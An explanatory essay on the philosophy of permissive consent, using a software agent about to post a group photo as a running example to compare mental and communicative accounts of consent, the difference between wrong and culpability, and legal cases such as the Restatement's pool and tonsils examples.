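# Consent and autonomous agents: what consent is, how it makes acts permissible, and how an agent can act on it

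## What consent does, and the terms needed to describe it

Consent, in its most common moral and legal sense, is a person's permission for someone else to do what that other person would otherwise have a duty not to do. For example, a patient consents to an operation, and a farmer consents to walkers crossing a field. Philosophers call this permissive consent, which Dougherty (2021) describes in *Consent* as consent that releases people from duties. Political theorists also write about the consent of the governed, and contract lawyers about consent to terms, but permissive consent is the kind central to medical and sexual ethics. Whether someone gave it also decides many cases of trespass and battery.

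The computer scientist Munindar Singh gives an example of software that needs consent in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022). A woman called Alice has a software agent, a program that acts on her behalf, and the agent is about to post a picture of her with some friends. Alice may well have agreed to this kind of posting already, but the friends in the picture have not. Singh holds that the agent must obtain their consent too, whether explicitly or in some other way. He doesn't name the friends, so this report calls two of them Ben and Carla. Alice is the user, and Ben and Carla are affected persons, people the program does not work for but whose interests its action affects. If the agent asks Ben for consent, he is the consent-giver, and Alice, acting through her agent, is the consent-receiver.

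If Ben says yes, Alice no longer wrongs him by posting the picture, even though the picture and the people who will see it are the same. Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* gives the example of a mug. I may not take your mug, because it is yours, but if you lend it to me, I do you no wrong by taking it. Your consent also changes other people's reasons. If I took the mug without asking, bystanders would have some reason to help you get it back, and your consent removes that reason. Bolinger adds that other things can also make the taking permissible, such as needing the mug to save a life. Similarly, if Ben were missing and the picture would help a search party, Alice could probably post it without his consent, because the need to find him would justify it.

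*The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) gave this effect its best-known name. Hurd, a legal theorist, found it remarkable that people can create and remove others' rights and obligations with just a nod. In Hurd's examples, someone who would otherwise be trespassing is a dinner guest, and what would have been a battery is a handshake. Consent also makes the difference between stealing a thing and receiving it as a present, between intruding on someone's privacy and being intimate with them, and between "a commercial appropriation of name and likeness" and a biography. The last two are closest to Alice's photo. Writers on consent often open with this list. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, and Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent*, both quote it in their first few lines.

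The list is slightly untidy. Simons notes that the philosopher Victor Tadros has criticised it, arguing that the examples do not simply illustrate the force of consent. Someone who gives away a book, for example, permits another person to take it and also transfers ownership. A loan is a clearer example because it removes only the borrower's duty to leave the book alone, and the lender still owns the book.

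Hurd also describes a weaker effect, which she calls a "stained permission". The act stays wrong in some respect, but the person who consented can no longer object to it as a violation of their rights. If Ben agrees to let Alice post a picture of him asleep with his mouth open, posting it may still be a bit mean, but he can't complain that she did it without his permission.

### Claims, duties, permissions and powers

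Most writers on consent describe these changes in a vocabulary that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) developed for legal rights. Hohfeld objected that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the modern definitions, and four terms are enough to describe the photo example.

Ben has a *claim* against Alice that she not post the picture if, and only if, Alice has a *duty* to Ben not to post it. The claim and the duty are the same relation, described from Ben's side and from Alice's. The duty must be owed to Ben, because Alice might also have reasons not to post the picture that are unrelated to what she owes him, such as her employer's dislike of her being online.

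Alice has a *permission* to post, which Hohfeld called a privilege, if and only if she has no duty not to post. The permission does not oblige her to post or Ben to help her, so he can still remove his name from the picture once it is up. When Hurd writes that consent creates "rights" for others, she must mean at least a permission in this sense.

A *power* is the ability to change any of these relations, whether one's own or someone else's. Ben has a power over his claim, and when he consents, he uses it to end Alice's duty to him and give her a permission. The encyclopedia's example is a neighbour who waives his claim that you keep off his property by inviting you in. The owner of a computer can waive the claim and let someone use the machine (as in consenting to a loan), annul the claim by abandoning the machine, or transfer the claim to a new owner (as in a gift).

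Because claims and duties run between particular people, Ben's consent changes only what Alice owes him. She still has a duty to Carla. *The Scope of Consent* explains that a person can typically release others only from obligations they owe to that person. Ben therefore cannot consent for Carla, and neither can Alice, however broad the settings she accepted when she installed the program. Hohfeld calls Carla's protection an immunity, meaning that nobody else can alter her claim. A picture of five friends can need consent from each of them, and if one refuses, the duty to that friend remains.

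All of this assumes that Ben and Carla have a claim. Whether they have one over an ordinary party picture is debatable, and depends on where Alice took it, what it shows and who will see it. If they have no claim, their consent has nothing to remove, and asking them is only good manners. An agent that asked for consent to everything would misunderstand when consent is needed, and would also annoy people.

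### Wanting, promising, forgiving and failing to object

People often consent to things that they would prefer not to happen. Simons, drawing on the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, gives the case of a boring guest. A invites B to dinner out of a sense of obligation and hopes that B will decline. B comes, and is exactly as dull as A had feared. However much A regrets the evening, B is not a trespasser. Simons's explanation is that consent requires willingness to permit the conduct, which is compatible with having no desire for it. He compares a welcome kiss from a partner with a long, unpleasant kiss on the cheek from an oblivious aunt, which one puts up with. Both are consensual. Reluctance matters only when it comes from illegitimate pressure, and then the trouble lies with the pressure. (To succeed in removing a duty, consent must also meet conditions of validity: on the standard view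 the person gives it freely, knowingly and competently.)

A person can also welcome an act without having consented to it. Ben might be delighted to find his picture on Alice's page even though he never permitted her to put it there. Simons warns against a standard on which a person consents whenever they *would* have welcomed the act if someone had asked, since people who are asleep or unconscious would then count as consenting to a great deal. He prefers to think of consent as something like a decision to permit. A software agent that predicts from Ben's past behaviour that he likes this sort of picture may therefore still have no information about what he has permitted.

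Promising is the act most like consent, and Hurd treats the two together. Both change what people owe one another, but a promise creates an obligation for the person who makes it, while consent releases someone else from one. If Alice promises to crop Carla out of the picture, Alice takes on a duty and Carla gains a claim. If Carla instead consents to being in it, Alice loses a duty and Carla takes on none. Only Carla can release Alice from the promise, but Carla can withdraw her own consent at any time before the picture goes up. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) argues that a person's present refusal should defeat their earlier agreement because a rule giving priority to present consent serves our interests best. It keeps our options open and makes others less likely to misjudge whether we consent. So if Carla refuses before the picture goes up, Alice's agent cannot rely on the yes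 it stored last month.

A person can either consent or forgive by saying "It's okay." *The Possibility of Preemptive Forgiving* (Cornell 2017) distinguishes the two by what each gives up. If I let you draw water from my well, I waive my claim to keep you away from it, and you no longer have a duty to stay away. If you cut down my apple tree and I forgive you, I give up my complaint against you, but you still should not have done it. So if the agent posts before Ben consents and Ben later forgives Alice, his forgiveness does not count as late consent.

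Cornell argues that permission and forgiveness differ in more than timing. On his view, a person can give up her complaint about an act beforehand and still leave the duty not to do it in place. He rejects the argument that giving up the complaint in advance gives up the claim, and so permits the act. That argument assumes that to have a claim is to be the person who could complain if someone broke the duty. Carla might tell Alice, "You shouldn't post it, but I know you will, and I won't hold it against you." That sounds intelligible to me, and an agent that recorded it as a yes would have misread her.

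Consent and forgiveness may also differ in how far we control them. Ryu and Sewell (2025), in *Forgiveness*, describe Gemma, whose fiancé Jamal cheats on her weeks before their wedding. He apologises, and she wishes she could forgive him but finds that she can't. Ryu and Sewell conclude that forgiveness is not the kind of power that consent is commonly taken to be, because someone who has such a power and wants to use it ordinarily can. Other philosophers, including Cornell, do treat forgiveness as a power.

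Silence can sometimes amount to consent, or at least be good evidence of it. Simons borrows an example from the philosopher A. John Simmons, in which the chair of a board meeting proposes to meet again next Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and the chair may properly conclude that everyone has agreed. The board members heard the question, could easily have answered it, and knew how the chair would take their silence. Ben and Carla haven't objected to the picture either, but they don't know that Alice is about to post it, so she can't infer anything from their silence. A message from Alice's agent to a group chat ("posting this tonight unless anyone minds") would meet the conditions in the board example only for the friends who have read it, so it is much weaker than the chair's question.

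### Wrong and culpability

Suppose now that the agent asks Ben, and his younger brother, who has picked up Ben's phone, answers yes. The agent posts the picture. Ben did not consent on anyone's account of consent, so Alice has breached her duty to him. She has also done what a careful person would do, and it would be harsh to blame her. A *wrong* is a breach of a duty that the actor owes to someone. *Culpability* is the actor's blameworthiness, given what the actor believed. Here there is a wrong without culpability, and the wrong still has consequences: as Bolinger notes, an innocent mistake does nothing to reduce the wrong or the compensation due for it. At the least, Alice should take the picture down. (Whether a program can itself be culpable is another matter. Singh suggests only that Alice's agent may have a formal duty towards her friends, one that reflects her own moral duty not to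 exploit them.)

A person can also be culpable without doing wrong, though such cases are harder to agree on. Simons cites an illustration from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. A man tells one neighbour that he is glad for all his neighbours to use his swimming pool. Another neighbour, who has heard nothing of this, swims in it. According to the *Restatement*, he may not be liable for trespass, because the owner was in fact willing. But the swimmer had no reason to think so, which seems a fair ground for blaming him. Hurd observes that in criminal law, culpability without wrongdoing is typically enough only for an attempt, since a completed crime requires both.

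Anyone who thinks that consent must reach the person it permits will reject the *Restatement*'s verdict on the pool and say that the swimmer trespassed. This disagreement raises the question of what consent is, including whether it is complete in the owner's mind or must be expressed outwardly, and to whom. A second question is how consent legitimises an intrusion that may be physically identical without it, and why some apparent agreements fail to do so. A third is how an agent can act on consent before any court has ruled on whether it existed.

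Singh raised these questions with AI researchers in 2022 and complained that their field had used consent without any way to represent it or reason about it. He also observed that the existing literature mostly takes a retrospective view, as a court does when it decides whether someone violated consent. Alice's agent needs a prospective view. With an old yes from Alice, a reply that may or may not have come from Ben and no reply from Carla, it has to decide whether to post the picture, ask again or leave the picture alone.

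## Consent as an act or state of mind

Ben reads Alice's message about the picture, decides that she may post it, and puts his phone away without answering. On the mental view, he has already consented, because consent requires only the right attitude or decision. A reply would just tell Alice about it. If she posts the picture without waiting for one, she may be rude or careless, but she breaches no duty to Ben. On the communicative view, Ben has not yet consented, because consent also requires outward behaviour that expresses the decision, or at least an attempt to express it.

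Ordinary speech doesn't settle whether consent is an act or a state of mind. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, cites the oddness of the sentence "I consented to the operation, but I didn't tell anyone" as a point for the communicative view. The entry adds that most jurisdictions nevertheless define legal consent as a state of mind. Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, points out that a competent speaker can ask whether someone who consented also told the other person. The question would be confused if "consent" simply meant a kind of telling.

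### Four versions of the attitude

Philosophers who hold the mental view disagree about which attitude consent is. Hurd gives the most demanding account, on which to consent is to intend the other person's act. She draws on criminal law to specify what the consent-giver must intend, which is whatever the other person would have to be culpable with respect to if there were no consent. In trespass, this is entering the land, so an owner who consents must intend that the visitor enter it.

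In *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, a reply to Hurd, Alexander (1996) agrees that consent is a mental state but doubts that anyone can intend another person's act. Even if one could, people who consent are often relieved when the other person doesn't go ahead, as when a host invites a boring guest and hopes he will decline. In *The Ontology of Consent*, Alexander (2014) instead describes consent as waiving one's moral or legal objection to the act. On this account, having this attitude requires some idea of rights, or of what one may object to.

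Ferzan (2016), in *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape*, takes consent to be a simpler decision, "this is okay with me", which she also calls willed acquiescence. Her concern with Alexander's version is that people who let someone cross a boundary often just choose to allow it, without thinking about their rights. Westen (2004), in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases*, gives a broader account. He holds that a person acquiesces if she wants the act unconditionally, prefers it to the alternatives she believes she has, or cares so little that she is willing to leave it to others.

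Whether Ben satisfies these accounts depends on what he was thinking when he put his phone away. Suppose he thinks he looks dreadful in the picture and hopes Alice will pick another, but she has done him a lot of favours, so he decides that she may post it if she likes. He has consented on Alexander's and Ferzan's accounts, but not on Hurd's, because he does not intend that she post it and will be relieved if she forgets. Westen's account is harder to apply, because Ben is willing to leave the choice to Alice but neither wants nor prefers to have the picture up, and he is far from indifferent.

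Now suppose that Alice's message ended with a warning that if Ben makes a fuss, she will post a much worse picture. Ben is furious, but he would rather have this picture online than the worse one. He acquiesces in Westen's sense, since he prefers the posting to what he believes is the alternative. On Alexander's account he has not consented, because he still objects. Alexander thinks acquiescence is too weak a test because people can acquiesce in something they object to and know they cannot stop. Ferzan concedes that Alexander has a point.

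Alexander and Ferzan also differ from each other. Suppose Ben believes that whoever takes a party picture may do what they like with it, and thinks only "fine by me". For Ferzan, that thought is enough for consent. For Alexander, Ben must waive his objection, and it is doubtful whether he can waive one he doesn't think he has.

The reluctant Ben seems to me a serious problem for Hurd's version. He has decided that Alice may post the picture, and hoping that she won't doesn't mean he hasn't decided. The furious Ben seems less of a problem for Westen, who does not claim that acquiescence by itself releases anyone from a duty. Westen separates factual consent, a person's actual choice, from legal consent, which also requires whatever competence, knowledge and freedom a legal system demands. He illustrates the difference with two rape statutes of the 1970s. Under the Canadian statute, a choice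 extorted by threats counted as consent but had no legal effect, while under the English statute only choices with legal effect counted as consent. Courts could therefore reach the same verdict under either statute but describe it differently.

Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of Westen's book on consent, prefers to reserve the word "consent" for choices that change what people owe one another, and to call other choices "acquiescence". She allows that this disagreement may be largely semantic. She also claims that the right mental state is sufficient only for what she calls prima facie consent, which youth, insanity or duress can defeat.

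Westen also denies that the criminal law must define consent as an attitude. A legislature that grades crimes partly by harm, as most do when they punish murder more than attempted murder, has reason to ask what the victim chose. A legislature that grades them by blameworthiness alone has reason to ask what the victim expressed, since that is what the accused had to go on. Westen is less neutral about morality. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) say they each describe the attitude slightly differently, but all three hold that it can alter the morality of another person's conduct even if nobody communicates it.

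### The argument from autonomy

The main argument for the mental view comes from Hurd, and Ferzan and Alexander have added to it. It runs roughly as follows.

1. An autonomous person can create and remove duties that others owe her.
2. Consent has its force because it is an exercise of this control.
3. To exercise the control is to will a change, and willing takes place in the mind.
4. A word, a nod or a signature informs other people of what a person has willed, and adds nothing to it.

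So consent is complete before anyone hears of it.

Ferzan plausibly observes that without the power to permit others to touch us or our property, life would be lonely and harsh, because nobody could ever do so without wronging us. Willing also seems to be something people do, not just a feeling that comes over them. Ferzan compares it to adding two and two or choosing an ice cream, neither of which requires saying anything aloud.

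Consent's role in giving people control does not show that a state of mind alone is enough for consent. Ferzan traces promising to autonomy too, yet she accepts that a promise nobody hears is only a silent vow, which creates no duty to anyone. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, asks how an appeal to autonomy can then show that consent, unlike promising, needs no communication.

Renzo nevertheless defends a version of the mental view by asking why people want the power to consent. He argues that they want to control what others owe them, and that further requirements would reduce that control. If consent required the other person to understand the message, a distracted friend or a spam filter could prevent someone from lending a bike. Renzo also imagines a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't reach him,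 doesn't want him to become a thief, and decides to let him have the money. On Renzo's analysis, the son still acts wrongly and disrespectfully, but he does not steal. Renzo rejects the alternative description, that the father forgives his son, because forgiveness comes after a wrong and the father values being able to prevent one. He admits that people's intuitions about the case will differ.

Hurd and Hurtig both appeal to people who cannot express anything. Hurd describes people who can neither speak nor move, and whose will is their only substantial power. Hurd thinks it cruel to say that they cannot make another person's touch consensual by welcoming it. Hurtig's example is a fully alert but paralysed patient who decides in favour of an operation. I find this the most persuasive case for the view that consent is a state of mind, but the patient gains little by consenting. No surgeon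 can find out about her decision, so it can't get her the operation. It ensures only that a surgeon who operates for other reasons does not wrong her by operating without consent.

Hurtig supports the claim that signals merely inform with an example about letters. A friend writes to ask whether she may stay at your house. You read her letter on Monday and post a reply that evening saying yes, which she reads on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks you obviously consented on Monday and she found out on Wednesday. He adds that legislatures can give people rights before those people hear of them. He is probably right about Monday, but by Monday evening you had written and posted a letter. The example is therefore evidence against the view that the consent-receiver must get the message, but not against the weaker requirement that the consent-giver express the decision somehow.

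In a cleaner example, Renzo imagines devices that everyone has to wear and that light up when the wearer waives a claim, such as her claim that a friend not take her car. The wearer is not sending a message, just as a person who sweats is not telling people that she is hot. Renzo doubts that a friend who saw the light would do wrong by taking the car without also waiting for her to say something. Detecting desires alone would not be enough, because people can want something without authorising it. Whether the example is convincing may depend on whether one thinks that people have good reason to keep a decision to themselves for a while before it takes effect.

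### The lawn mower and the scarf

Alexander and Ferzan also compare consent to abandonment, by which an owner gives up a thing without giving it to anyone. They think that an owner can do this by decision alone. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, quotes Alexander's example before answering it. Jane is tired of her unreliable lawn mower and leaves it in her driveway, intending never to claim it again. Jim takes it. He is not a thief, because the mower now belongs to nobody. Jane often leaves it there, so he might naturally think that it is still hers. If he does, he has attempted theft but not committed it. Ferzan says much the same of a bicycle whose owner decides to leave it unclaimed. She argues that if people can give up property without telling anyone, there is no reason why they can't consent in the same way.

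Dougherty denies that people can abandon things just by deciding to. Harriet has left her scarf at Ian's party, and Ian messages her about it. She thinks it isn't worth the journey and decides to abandon it, but doesn't reply. Later she thinks she was being lazy, and writes to arrange a time to collect it. Surely she is claiming her own scarf, not asking Ian for a present. But abandonment is final, so if her silent decision had been enough, the scarf would no longer have been hers to claim.

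He also argues that autonomy supports requiring an act, because Harriet has more control if she can change her mind until she has shown that she is giving up the scarf. The requirement doesn't burden her, since she needn't announce anything. If she leaves the scarf unclaimed for long enough, that will eventually count as an indication that she has given it up. Ferzan herself reports that the law requires an act of relinquishment as well as an intention, and explains the act requirement as a precaution about evidence. Dougherty finds it simpler to suppose that the act is part of abandoning. He also suspects that rules about abandonment are largely conventional, in which case we may learn little from them about consent to being touched.

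The scarf is a good counterexample to the idea that someone can abandon property silently, but it doesn't show that consent needs behaviour. It works because abandonment is final, so Harriet couldn't reverse a silent decision to abandon the scarf. But if she silently decides that Ian may wear it, she can silently change her mind an hour later, and she has lost nothing. Dougherty's reply therefore removes one argument for the mental view without refuting the view itself.

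The analogy with abandoning property never strongly supported the view that silence is enough for consent. Manson (2016) notes in *Permissive consent* that an owner who abandons something gives up a claim in general, whereas consent usually permits particular people to do particular things. Renzo objects that such comparisons assume what they are meant to prove. Modelling consent on abandonment already assumes that silence is enough, while modelling it on promising, as Dougherty has done elsewhere, assumes that it is not.

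### The swimming pool and the tonsils

On the mental view, the swimmer in the *Restatement*'s example does not trespass, even though he never heard the owner tell another neighbour that everyone was welcome. The owner had already decided to let the neighbours in, so the swimmer's ignorance affects only what we think of him. Ferzan uses the case to support her account. She agrees that the swimmer was disrespectful, but says that people can show disrespect in many ways, and that whether he violated the owner's claim depends on what the owner chose to allow. Hurd's version of the mental view fits the case less well, because the owner may never have thought about this neighbour, and being glad for anyone to swim is not obviously the same as intending that this neighbour swim.

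The pool case is weaker evidence for the mental view than it seems, because the owner spoke. Someone can accept the same verdict while holding that consent must be expressed outwardly, though not necessarily to the person it permits. Dougherty makes this point about a similar story, in which Jane asks Ken to invite Jim to her pool party, but Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Jane had expressed her decision, even if Jim never learned of it.

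A case without any conversation is a fairer test. Ferzan imagines seeing her neighbour cross her lawn to get to the street and thinking "that is okay with me", without ever telling him. She concludes that he does not wrong her. Most people would probably agree, but so little is at stake that it is hard to be sure what they are agreeing to.

Another illustration in the *Restatement*, which Ferzan also quotes, raises the stakes. A patient agrees to an operation on his nose. He would like his tonsils out too, but forgets to mention it, and the surgeon removes them while he is under the anaesthetic. According to the *Restatement*, the patient's willingness counts as consent and the surgeon is not liable. (The example is hypothetical, and neither the *Restatement*'s reporters nor Simons could find a real case of consent that nobody had expressed.)

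Most people will be more uneasy about the tonsils case than the lawn case. Some of the unease is surely about blame, since the surgeon took an outrageous risk. But the patient's attitude is also in doubt. He wanted his tonsils out, but it isn't clear that he ever decided to let this surgeon remove them that day. Westen counts a desire as acquiescence, so he can follow the *Restatement* here. Alexander would first have to establish that the patient had waived something.

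### Passing thoughts and private changes of mind

The tonsils case reflects a wider objection, that an attitude is too slight to release anyone from a duty. Ben might think "oh, let her" while brushing his teeth and never think of it again. Or he might not consider the picture at all, because he doesn't mind such things. If either is enough to release her, people permit a great deal without meaning to.

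According to Manson, Alexander answers that consent is an act, not a condition or disposition that might happen to someone. Ben is easy-going, so he would probably waive his objection if he thought about it, but he has not yet done so. Hurd likewise identifies consent with choice, not with desire as such. Alexander's answer deals with Ben's case, but it is harder for Westen to use, since he holds that indifference can be enough for consent.

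Ben's thought while brushing his teeth is a harder case for the mental view. Someone who says "sure" commits himself at a recognisable point, but there may be no such point in private thought. Ben might be unable to say afterwards whether he had decided or had only tried out the idea. A defender of the mental view can fairly say that the speed of the thought is not a problem, since a quick decision is still a decision and a muttered "sure" takes no longer.

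A different problem arises when someone changes their mind privately. Suppose Ben replies yes, but an hour later decides, without telling anyone, that Alice may not post the picture. If consent depends only on his state of mind, she wrongs him by posting it that evening, even though nothing on her phone could have shown her that he had changed his mind.

The usual reply separates wrong from culpability. Hurd discusses an American case of 1891, *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, in which a doctor was vaccinating immigrants against smallpox as they queued. One woman in the queue held out her arm without realising that she was about to get an injection. In Hurd's view the doctor violated her rights, but he had no good reason to suspect it, so we should excuse him. Alice would have the same excuse. (Alexander, Hurd and Westen also charge Dougherty's communicative view with misjudging culpability,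 which he denies.)

Renzo adds two limits on what a private decision can do. People cannot give or revoke consent to something that has already happened, since otherwise nobody could be sure they had acted permissibly. They also cannot use a secret change of mind as a trap. If I deliberately let you keep believing that you may take my car, I forfeit my claim that you not take it. So if Ben kept quiet to catch Alice out, he has no complaint, but if he meant to write and forgot, his claim still stands.

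Manson thinks the standard objections to the mental view can be met, but he rejects the view because he thinks consent changes other people's reasons in a way that no private act can. The replies here protect Alice from unfair blame and from Ben's malice, but she might want more. As Renzo himself stresses, the consent-receiver has a powerful interest in knowing what she owes, so that she can avoid wronging people. He points out that requiring communication wouldn't make her safe either, since messages go astray. But it would remove the risk that Ben withdraws his yes without doing anything, which on the mental view means Alice can wrong him even if she reads every message he sends and acts on the latest one.

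## Consent as something communicated

On the communicative view, Ben can withdraw his consent only by doing something that shows he has changed his mind. This gives Alice at least a chance of finding out.

The view has a model in the philosophy of language. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1911–1960) noticed that people sometimes act by speaking, rather than describe anything. In the right circumstances, saying "I promise to be there" makes the promise, rather than reporting one the speaker has already made in her head. Austin called such utterances performatives, and his other examples include naming a ship and placing a bet. A rough test for a performative is whether "hereby" fits, as it does in "I hereby promise" but not in "I hereby jog." Austin also distinguished two ways a performative can go wrong. If a passer-by smashes a bottle against a ship and shouts a name, the act misfires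 and the ship has no new name. If someone promises without meaning to keep her word, she abuses the procedure but has still promised.

"You may" can report a permission or, as a performative, give one. A receptionist who tells a visitor "you may park here" is usually reporting a rule that somebody else made, and she could be wrong about it. The owner of a driveway who says the same thing gives permission by saying it. On the mental view, Ben's "you may post it" is like the receptionist's remark, because it reports a permission that began when he made up his mind. If it is a performative, Alice had no permission until he spoke. Philosophy of Consent's *Overview on the metaphysics of consent*, a blog post, compares consenting to a procedure with christening a ship. "I hereby permit you" sounds natural, which supports the comparison, but only slightly, because people usually decide and speak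 at about the same time and so rarely need to distinguish the two in ordinary speech.

### Behaviour, attempt and uptake

Philosophers who think silent consent is impossible may still disagree about how much communication consent needs. Following Victor Tadros, Dougherty (2018) distinguishes several possible requirements in *On Wrongs and Crimes*. The consent-giver might have to behave in a way that gives the consent-receiver enough evidence of his intention to release her. He might only have to attempt to communicate, whether or not he succeeds. Or there might have to be *uptake*, meaning that the consent-receiver realises he is communicating consent.

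If Ben texts Alice a yes and she hasn't looked at her phone, he has produced evidence and attempted to communicate, but there is no uptake. A man who believes he is telepathic can attempt to communicate without moving at all. Tadros, who thinks an attempt is enough, accepts that this man can consent. For that reason Dougherty classifies the attempt requirement as a sophisticated version of the mental view. In practice, though, nearly everyone who attempts to communicate does something others can observe.

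Dougherty's own view, which he first defended in *Yes Means Yes* (2015), is that what consent requires depends on the stakes. It always requires an intention to consent and some public behaviour, and when the stakes are high that behaviour must be communication. So Ben may need to give only some public sign to consent to a party picture, while a patient has to tell the surgeon that the operation may go ahead.

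### The argument from promising

Dougherty's main argument in *Yes Means Yes* compares consent with promising. Smith's *Does morally valid consent require communication?* sets out the argument in three steps.

1. Consent and promising are counterparts. A promise creates a duty to a particular person, and consent removes one. In both cases that person controls the duty, and anyone who breaches it wrongs her in particular and ought to make it up to her.
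2. Promises require communication. They allow people to rely on each other, which works only if the person who received a promise can hold the other to it. For that, both must believe that the promise took place, and each must believe that the other believes it. Communication is the only reliable way to guarantee these beliefs.
3. Consent allows people to be intimate, have operations and share their belongings. This too depends on holding people to account, and so on the same kind of shared belief. Consent therefore requires public behaviour, which will typically be communication.

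Consent is most like releasing someone from a promise, since both remove a duty. If Alice has promised Carla to crop her out of the picture, it seems that Carla must tell Alice she is released before Alice is free to leave her in. In a passage that Renzo quotes, Dougherty asks why consent should be any different. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016) quotes another of Dougherty's examples, in which Paula writes to Tim that he may stay in her house and that she will stock the fridge. Dougherty thinks it would be odd if the permission took effect before she began writing but the promise did not.

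Alexander and colleagues accept that promises need communication but deny that consent does. According to Smith, their reason is that a promise puts someone under an obligation and consent doesn't. Smith replies that releasing someone from a promise creates no obligation either, yet they agree that it needs communication. Withdrawing consent does restore a duty, so by their reasoning people should have to communicate it, but Alexander and colleagues deny this. This is a serious difficulty for their view. Smith also argues that consent does create an obligation not to complain afterwards. This is less convincing, because losing the right to complain may just be part of losing the claim that the consent waived.

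Renzo also mentions that many philosophers think a promise binds only if the other person accepts it, whereas consent needs no acceptance. This might explain why only promises need communication, but it doesn't explain why Alice must hear that Carla has released her, since people don't normally have to accept a release. Heir (2025), in *Promises and Consent*, points out that people can revoke consent to an act such as sex more readily than they can revoke a promise. Consent might therefore need less formality, but the ease of revoking it also makes it more important to communicate a withdrawal. As Philosophical Disquisitions observes, it seems worse to go on using someone's property after she has silently changed her mind than to go on keeping a promise from which she has silently released you.

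A defender of the mental view could instead withdraw the concession about promises. Suppose Carla stops caring about the picture and silently decides that Alice needn't crop it, and then Alice forgets and posts the whole thing. Alice has been careless about her promise, but it isn't obvious that Carla has anything to complain about. If Carla can release Alice from the promise without telling her, the comparison with promising supports the mental view.

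The step from shared belief to communication is also questionable. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of someone who always looks after a friend's cat when the friend is away. Over time, both may come to believe that this is a duty, though neither has said so. The post concludes that communication is the most reliable way to produce shared belief, which is a weaker claim than that promises require communication. Even if promising and consent are useful mainly because people communicate, it doesn't follow that every promise or act of consent must be communicated, just as a banknote forgotten in a drawer is still money even though money is useful because people spend it.

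### The argument from shared understanding

Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, also argues from what people believe about each other, but without relying on promises. He argues, against a common assumption, that consent matters for more than the control it gives the person who consents. Suppose a woman wants to borrow a book that her friend treasures because his mother gave it to him. The friend could use locks and alarms to control what happens to the book. If silent consent is possible, he could also control whether she wrongs him by taking it. Healey thinks it would still matter that she ask. By asking, she lets them both understand that she treats his consent as a condition of taking the book, and this understanding is part of what makes their friendship valuable.

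Healey defines shared understanding as a kind of common belief. Both people take each other's claims into account as they should, both believe that they do, and each believes that the other believes it. He compares this to two people at a traffic light. Each can see the light and knows that the other can see it too, so they can interpret each other's behaviour as well as decide whether to go. With consent, the owner of the book controls the light. Healey therefore proposes a publicity condition, under which an act counts as giving consent only if both people can observe it and both know that they can. He doesn't require uptake, because consent would then again depend on facts hidden in another person's mind.

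One objection is that the friend's thoughtlessness in taking the book without asking has nothing to do with whether the owner consented. Healey replies that the friend can avoid being thoughtless only by letting the owner's consent guide her, so their interest in avoiding thoughtlessness must help to determine the rules of consent. This is plausible, but an interest can help to determine a rule without settling what the rule is. Healey himself warns against inferring the rules directly from the interests, and leaves a full defence of the publicity condition for another paper.

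Tadros argues partly from how much two people might value the fact that one of them has consented. Dougherty similarly objects that a permission doesn't exist just because it would be valuable for someone to have it. By the same reasoning, the value of public consent doesn't show that private consent has no effect.

Healey makes his case mainly for friends and sexual partners, and allows that it may not suit arm's-length economic dealings. His argument fits Alice and Ben well, but it has less force for a stranger in the background of the picture, who will never meet Alice and has no friendship with her to protect.

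### Willing but silent

Alexander and colleagues also object that the communicative view implies too harsh a judgment of some people. Because they are asking what the criminal law should punish, they use a sexual example, in which a woman is willing but resists. Dougherty replaces it with a less contentious example that he thinks strengthens their objection. Two shy people have sex, both willing but saying nothing, and the man assumes that the woman would refuse if she were unwilling. Dougherty compares this man with one who has sex with a woman he knows is unwilling, though she too has said nothing. If consent requires communication, neither man had consent, and both knew that the woman hadn't communicated it. Alexander and colleagues conclude that Dougherty must regard the two men as equally culpable.

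The table shows the verdicts for these and other combinations. "Wrong" means that the act breaches the duty consent would have removed. The row on the insincere yes combines Bolinger's description of the mental view with the definition that Alexander and colleagues attribute to Dougherty, in which consent is an attitude plus its communication.

| Attitude | Communication | What the actor believes | Mental view | Communicative view |
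|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The person is willing and has said so | No wrong, not culpable | No wrong, not culpable |
| Present | Absent | The person is willing but has not said so | No wrong, not culpable | Lesser wrong, culpable for it |
| Absent | Present | The person is willing and has said so | Wrong, not culpable | Wrong, not culpable |
| Absent | Absent | The person is unwilling and has not said so | Wrong, culpable | Graver wrong, culpable for it |
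| Present | Present | The person is willing but has not said so | No wrong, not culpable | No wrong, culpable for an attempt |

Dougherty replies by distinguishing "lesser" from "graver" wrongs. An act is either permissible or not, but wrongs come in degrees. Stealing a pear and murdering someone are both impermissible, but murder is worse. He argues that sex without communicated consent is wrong, and much worse if it is also against the person's will. He also accepts the verdict in the last row, which Alexander and colleagues find even more problematic. If consent requires communication, someone who goes ahead believing there has been no communication is attempting to act without consent.

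Dougherty suggests two ways in which the law could reflect the difference. It could punish only sex against a person's will and leave the lesser wrong unpunished, as it does with many broken promises. Or it could define two offences, one for acting without the person's willingness and a less serious one for acting without communicated agreement. Dougherty doesn't choose between them. When the American Law Institute was revising its model criminal code, one draft included a misdemeanour like the second of these offences, but in 2016 the Institute's council decided against it and defined consent as willingness. Ferzan warns that if the law required consent to be expressed, someone could be convicted who reasonably believed that the other person was willing, and who had therefore done nothing culpable. With two offences, that person would get a lighter sentence but would still have a conviction.

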